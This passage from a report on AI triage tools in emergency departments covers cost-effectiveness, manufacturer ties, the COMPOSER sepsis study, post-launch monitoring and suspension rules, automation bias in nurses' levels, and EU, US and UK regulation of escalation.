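If a tool lets a crowded department treat 5% more patients, the same two methods give a break-even price of $66.02 or $4.69 per visit. If no extra patients arrive to use the freed capacity, the hospital can save only on overtime and temporary staff, and the break-even price under the fixed-cost method is $8.00. All these figures assume that the tool causes the gain, but some of the growth in visits may have come from patients returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased.

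A buyer would have to subtract the cost of escalation. If a senior clinician's time costs $3 a minute and the tool escalates 20% of patients for five minutes each, escalation would cost an average of $3 per arrival. That is most of the $4.69 but very little of the $66.02.

#### Ties to the manufacturer

Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, which belongs to the Danaher Corporation. Danaher also owns Beckman Coulter and funded the economic analysis. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for a Danaher company and are entitled to royalties from the technology. Hinson also co-authored the original study. Andrew Taylor, who led that study, reports research funding from Beckman Coulter. Six of the eight people who wrote the economic analysis declare a tie to a Danaher company.

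These ties are declared and don't make the results wrong. But researchers doing a before-and-after study have many choices about what to adjust for, so a hospital should give more weight to a randomised trial by people with no stake in the product.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

The closest evidence from live use of a model that can reject cases comes from COMPOSER, the sepsis model that returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar patients. The University of California San Diego began using it in two emergency departments in December 2022. When the predicted risk of sepsis was high enough, it alerted the nurse, who decided whether to call a physician.

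Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 adults with sepsis in the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after. They used the earlier data to predict what mortality would have been without COMPOSER, allowing for patients' illnesses, seasonal effects and longer trends. Predicted mortality was 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), and actual mortality was 9.5%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 more survivors in five months.

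More than half of that difference, 1.1 points, comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the measured fall was only 0.8 points. The prediction may be right, since the period after the launch ran from December to April, when many hospitals see sicker patients. But a reader who doubts it has much less reason to believe in the effect.

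Other results make it plausible that the alerts had an effect. Nurses received an average of only 1.65 alerts each per month and closed 5.9% of them without responding. In about 55% of cases they replied that they would notify a physician immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. However, nurses may have called physicians fastest about the patients who were most obviously ill and would have had early antibiotics anyway.

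Mortality fell significantly at one hospital, which mainly serves patients with few other options, and did not change significantly at the other, a specialist referral centre. Both departments started using COMPOSER, so the study had no comparison group without it over the same months. Boussina and colleagues also did not study how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

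Even if COMPOSER saved lives, nobody can tell how much the rejection step contributed. The launch introduced the risk model, rejection step, alert and staff training together, and no group got COMPOSER without the rejection step. Rejection may have helped by keeping false alarms rare enough for nurses to take the alerts seriously. It may also have made no difference, or suppressed a few useful alerts.

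An indeterminate result also reduces interruptions for staff by stopping COMPOSER from raising an alarm on doubtful grounds, whereas an escalation at triage brings staff to the patient and creates work. Good results with COMPOSER therefore provide little evidence of whether a busy department can handle escalated patients.

Researchers could measure the effect of rejection by switching that step on and off in random weeks. Deaths would be a difficult outcome to use, because detecting a difference of 1.9 points takes about 8,100 patients with sepsis, or nearly three years of patients at these two departments, and rejection alone would presumably have a smaller effect. Measuring false alarms and the time to antibiotics would give an answer much sooner.

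### Monitoring after the launch

A tool that passed every test can still get worse if the hospital changes its records software, a new illness spreads, or nurses begin to write shorter notes. The department therefore needs to keep measuring the tool's performance. The escalation rate is the easiest measure to start with because it doesn't require a reference level.

A department with 200 arrivals a day and a 20% escalation rate expects about 40 escalations a day. Chance alone will rarely push the number below 23 or above 57, so a day outside that range is a reason to check the data feed at once. A slow drift is easier to see in the weekly rate, which should stay between about 17% and 23% if only chance is affecting it. The department should also count the reasons for escalation. If "blood pressure missing" suddenly accounts for half of them, the fault is probably in the equipment or the software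 connection.

Experts should review a random sample of the answered cases every month, without seeing the tool's level, the nurse's level or the outcome, because these cases can be unsafe even when the escalation rate is steady. With 300 cases and an expected under-triage rate of 5%, the result will usually fall between about 2.5% and 7.5%, which is precise enough to reveal a doubling of the rate. It would make sense to take more of the sample from patients for whom the tool recommended level 3, 4 or 5, because a patient at level 1 can't have been under-triaged. The reviewers would then have to weight the results to get a rate for all the answered cases.

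A sample of this size will miss most of the worst errors. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 1,000 answered cases, 300 reviews a month will find one in about one month out of four. The department should also review every patient who had a bad outcome after a recommendation of level 3, 4 or 5. This includes patients who collapsed in the waiting room, went to intensive care within 24 hours, died, or went home and returned within 72 hours to be admitted. A bad outcome does not prove there was an error, because some of these patients were well when they arrived and became ill later.

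For escalated patients, the department should track how long the second clinician takes to arrive and how often nobody comes. Experts should also review a sample of the triage levels that clinicians assign. If clinicians start to under-triage these patients more often than the tool would have, the department should examine the handover, even if the software hasn't changed.

#### When to suspend the tool

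The department should agree on rules for suspension before the launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the tool running. These are examples:

- The nurse in charge of a shift can switch the tool off immediately if it shows levels that are plainly wrong or if values on the screen don't match the patient's record.
- The department suspends the tool if the daily number of escalations is outside the expected range for two days and nobody can explain why.
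- It suspends the tool if the lower 95% limit of the under-triage rate in the monthly review is above the agreed limit.
- After a death or serious injury that may be due to a wrong level, it suspends the tool for similar patients until the review is finished.

Staff should be able to switch the tool off without approval, but only a safety committee should be able to switch it back on. The department can also suspend it for one patient group by adding that group to the exclusion rules, provided senior staff can handle the extra escalations. Nurses need to triage without the tool from time to time so that they are in practice if it is suspended on a crowded night.

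Updates also often cause problems. A new model version, a changed prompt or a different cut-off can alter which patients the tool triages itself and which it hands to clinicians. After any such change, the supplier should repeat the tests on stored records, and the department should run the new version in silent mode alongside the old one.

### Why nurses' levels stop being independent evidence

Before launch, testers can usefully compare the tool's triage levels with the nurses' because the two are assigned independently. Once nurses see the tool's level, it influences some of the levels they record, so the two agree more often and the tool appears to improve even if it hasn't.

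Suppose the tool gives the wrong level to 100 of 1,000 patients. Nurses working alone would have given the same wrong level to 10 of those 100, so a comparison with the nurses' levels finds 90 errors. After the launch, the nurses see the tool's level and accept it for 50 of the 100. The comparison now finds only 50 errors, and the measured error rate drops from 9% to 5%. The tool's accuracy has not changed, but 40 more patients have the wrong level.

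Retraining on these records makes the problem worse, because the new model learns the old model's mistakes as correct answers. It may also become more confident in those mistakes and stop escalating the patients they affect. The levels nurses assign to escalated patients are less affected, since the tool showed no level for them, but these patients are a small and unusually difficult group. A model retrained only on them would learn little about ordinary patients.

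This also affects the three-department tool. Nurses saw its level before recording their own, so their levels can't serve as an independent check on it. Taylor and colleagues avoided most of this problem by judging triage against critical care and other outcomes, though these are not completely independent either, because good triage can prevent them.

There are three practical ways to keep some evidence clean:

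- **Nurses enter a level first.** Their initial entry is then mostly independent, and the department should store it separately from the final level. Over many months nurses may learn to anticipate the tool, so even these entries lose some value.
- **The software hides the tool's output for a random 5% of patients.** In a department with 200 arrivals a day, that gives about 300 uninfluenced levels a month. Those patients lose any benefit from the tool, so the department should let its ethics committee decide whether this is acceptable.
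- **Experts assign levels without seeing either one.** This is the most expensive method. It is also the only one of the three that can show when the nurse and the tool are both wrong.

### What the law requires

#### European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sorts AI systems by risk and sets the heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, with an entry for "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples on its AI Act help site, applies this entry to emergency department software that prioritises patients without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis.

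That wording leaves a question open, because a tool that estimates a patient's risk from vital signs arguably does perform a clinical assessment. Such a tool is probably a medical device, so it can be high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers products that an outside body must check before sale. In May 2026 the European Commission was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so a supplier should get legal advice on which part applies.

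*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a tool falls into both categories, the supplier follows the approval procedure for medical devices.

Two of the postponed duties are directly relevant to escalation. Article 13 requires suppliers to give hospitals instructions that state the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups. Article 14 requires them to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

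Neither article requires a tool to withhold a level. A supplier could probably comply with a tool that recommends a level for every patient, as long as nurses can override it and the instructions state where it is unreliable, such as in pregnancy. But a nurse at a busy desk is unlikely to remember a warning in the manual. A tool that checks for pregnancy and escalates pregnant patients applies the same limit without relying on the nurse's memory.

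Under the 2026 amendments, a supplier that lawfully sold a model of a tool in the EU before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that has never met Articles 13 and 14. Adding an escalation feature might count as a significant change, which would give suppliers of older tools a reason not to add one.

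The other provision lets the Commission reduce some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for regulated products if existing product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and which products. By 2 September 2027, it must also publish guidance on how to monitor tools after they are sold, with a voluntary template.

#### United States

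In the US, the main question is whether a triage tool counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has taken the view in its guidance that software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because clinicians have too little time for such a review.

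Because a triage nurse often has only a few minutes per patient, a supplier should not assume that a short explanation next to the triage level qualifies the tool for the exemption, and should ask the FDA before selling it. If the tool is a device, the FDA will review evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. Escalation can be part of that evidence, but no general rule requires it.

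#### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The NHS in England also has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a documented assessment of how the software could harm patients and of the measures that reduce each risk.

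These rules don't require escalation either, but they give a hospital a good place to deal with it. An obvious hazard to record is that a nurse might accept a wrong triage level, and escalation is one possible way to reduce that hazard. An unanswered escalation is a new hazard, which the hospital has to assess separately.

#### What a buyer can require

Since the law leaves the choice to suppliers and hospitals, a hospital that wants escalation has to ask for it in the contract. The contract can require the tool to withhold a triage level for cases outside its tested boundary, and require the supplier to report the under-triage rate among the cases the tool answers, at the answer rate the hospital has chosen. It can also give the hospital access to the stored records and confidence scores it needs for monitoring, advance notice of every update, and the right to suspend the tool without penalty.
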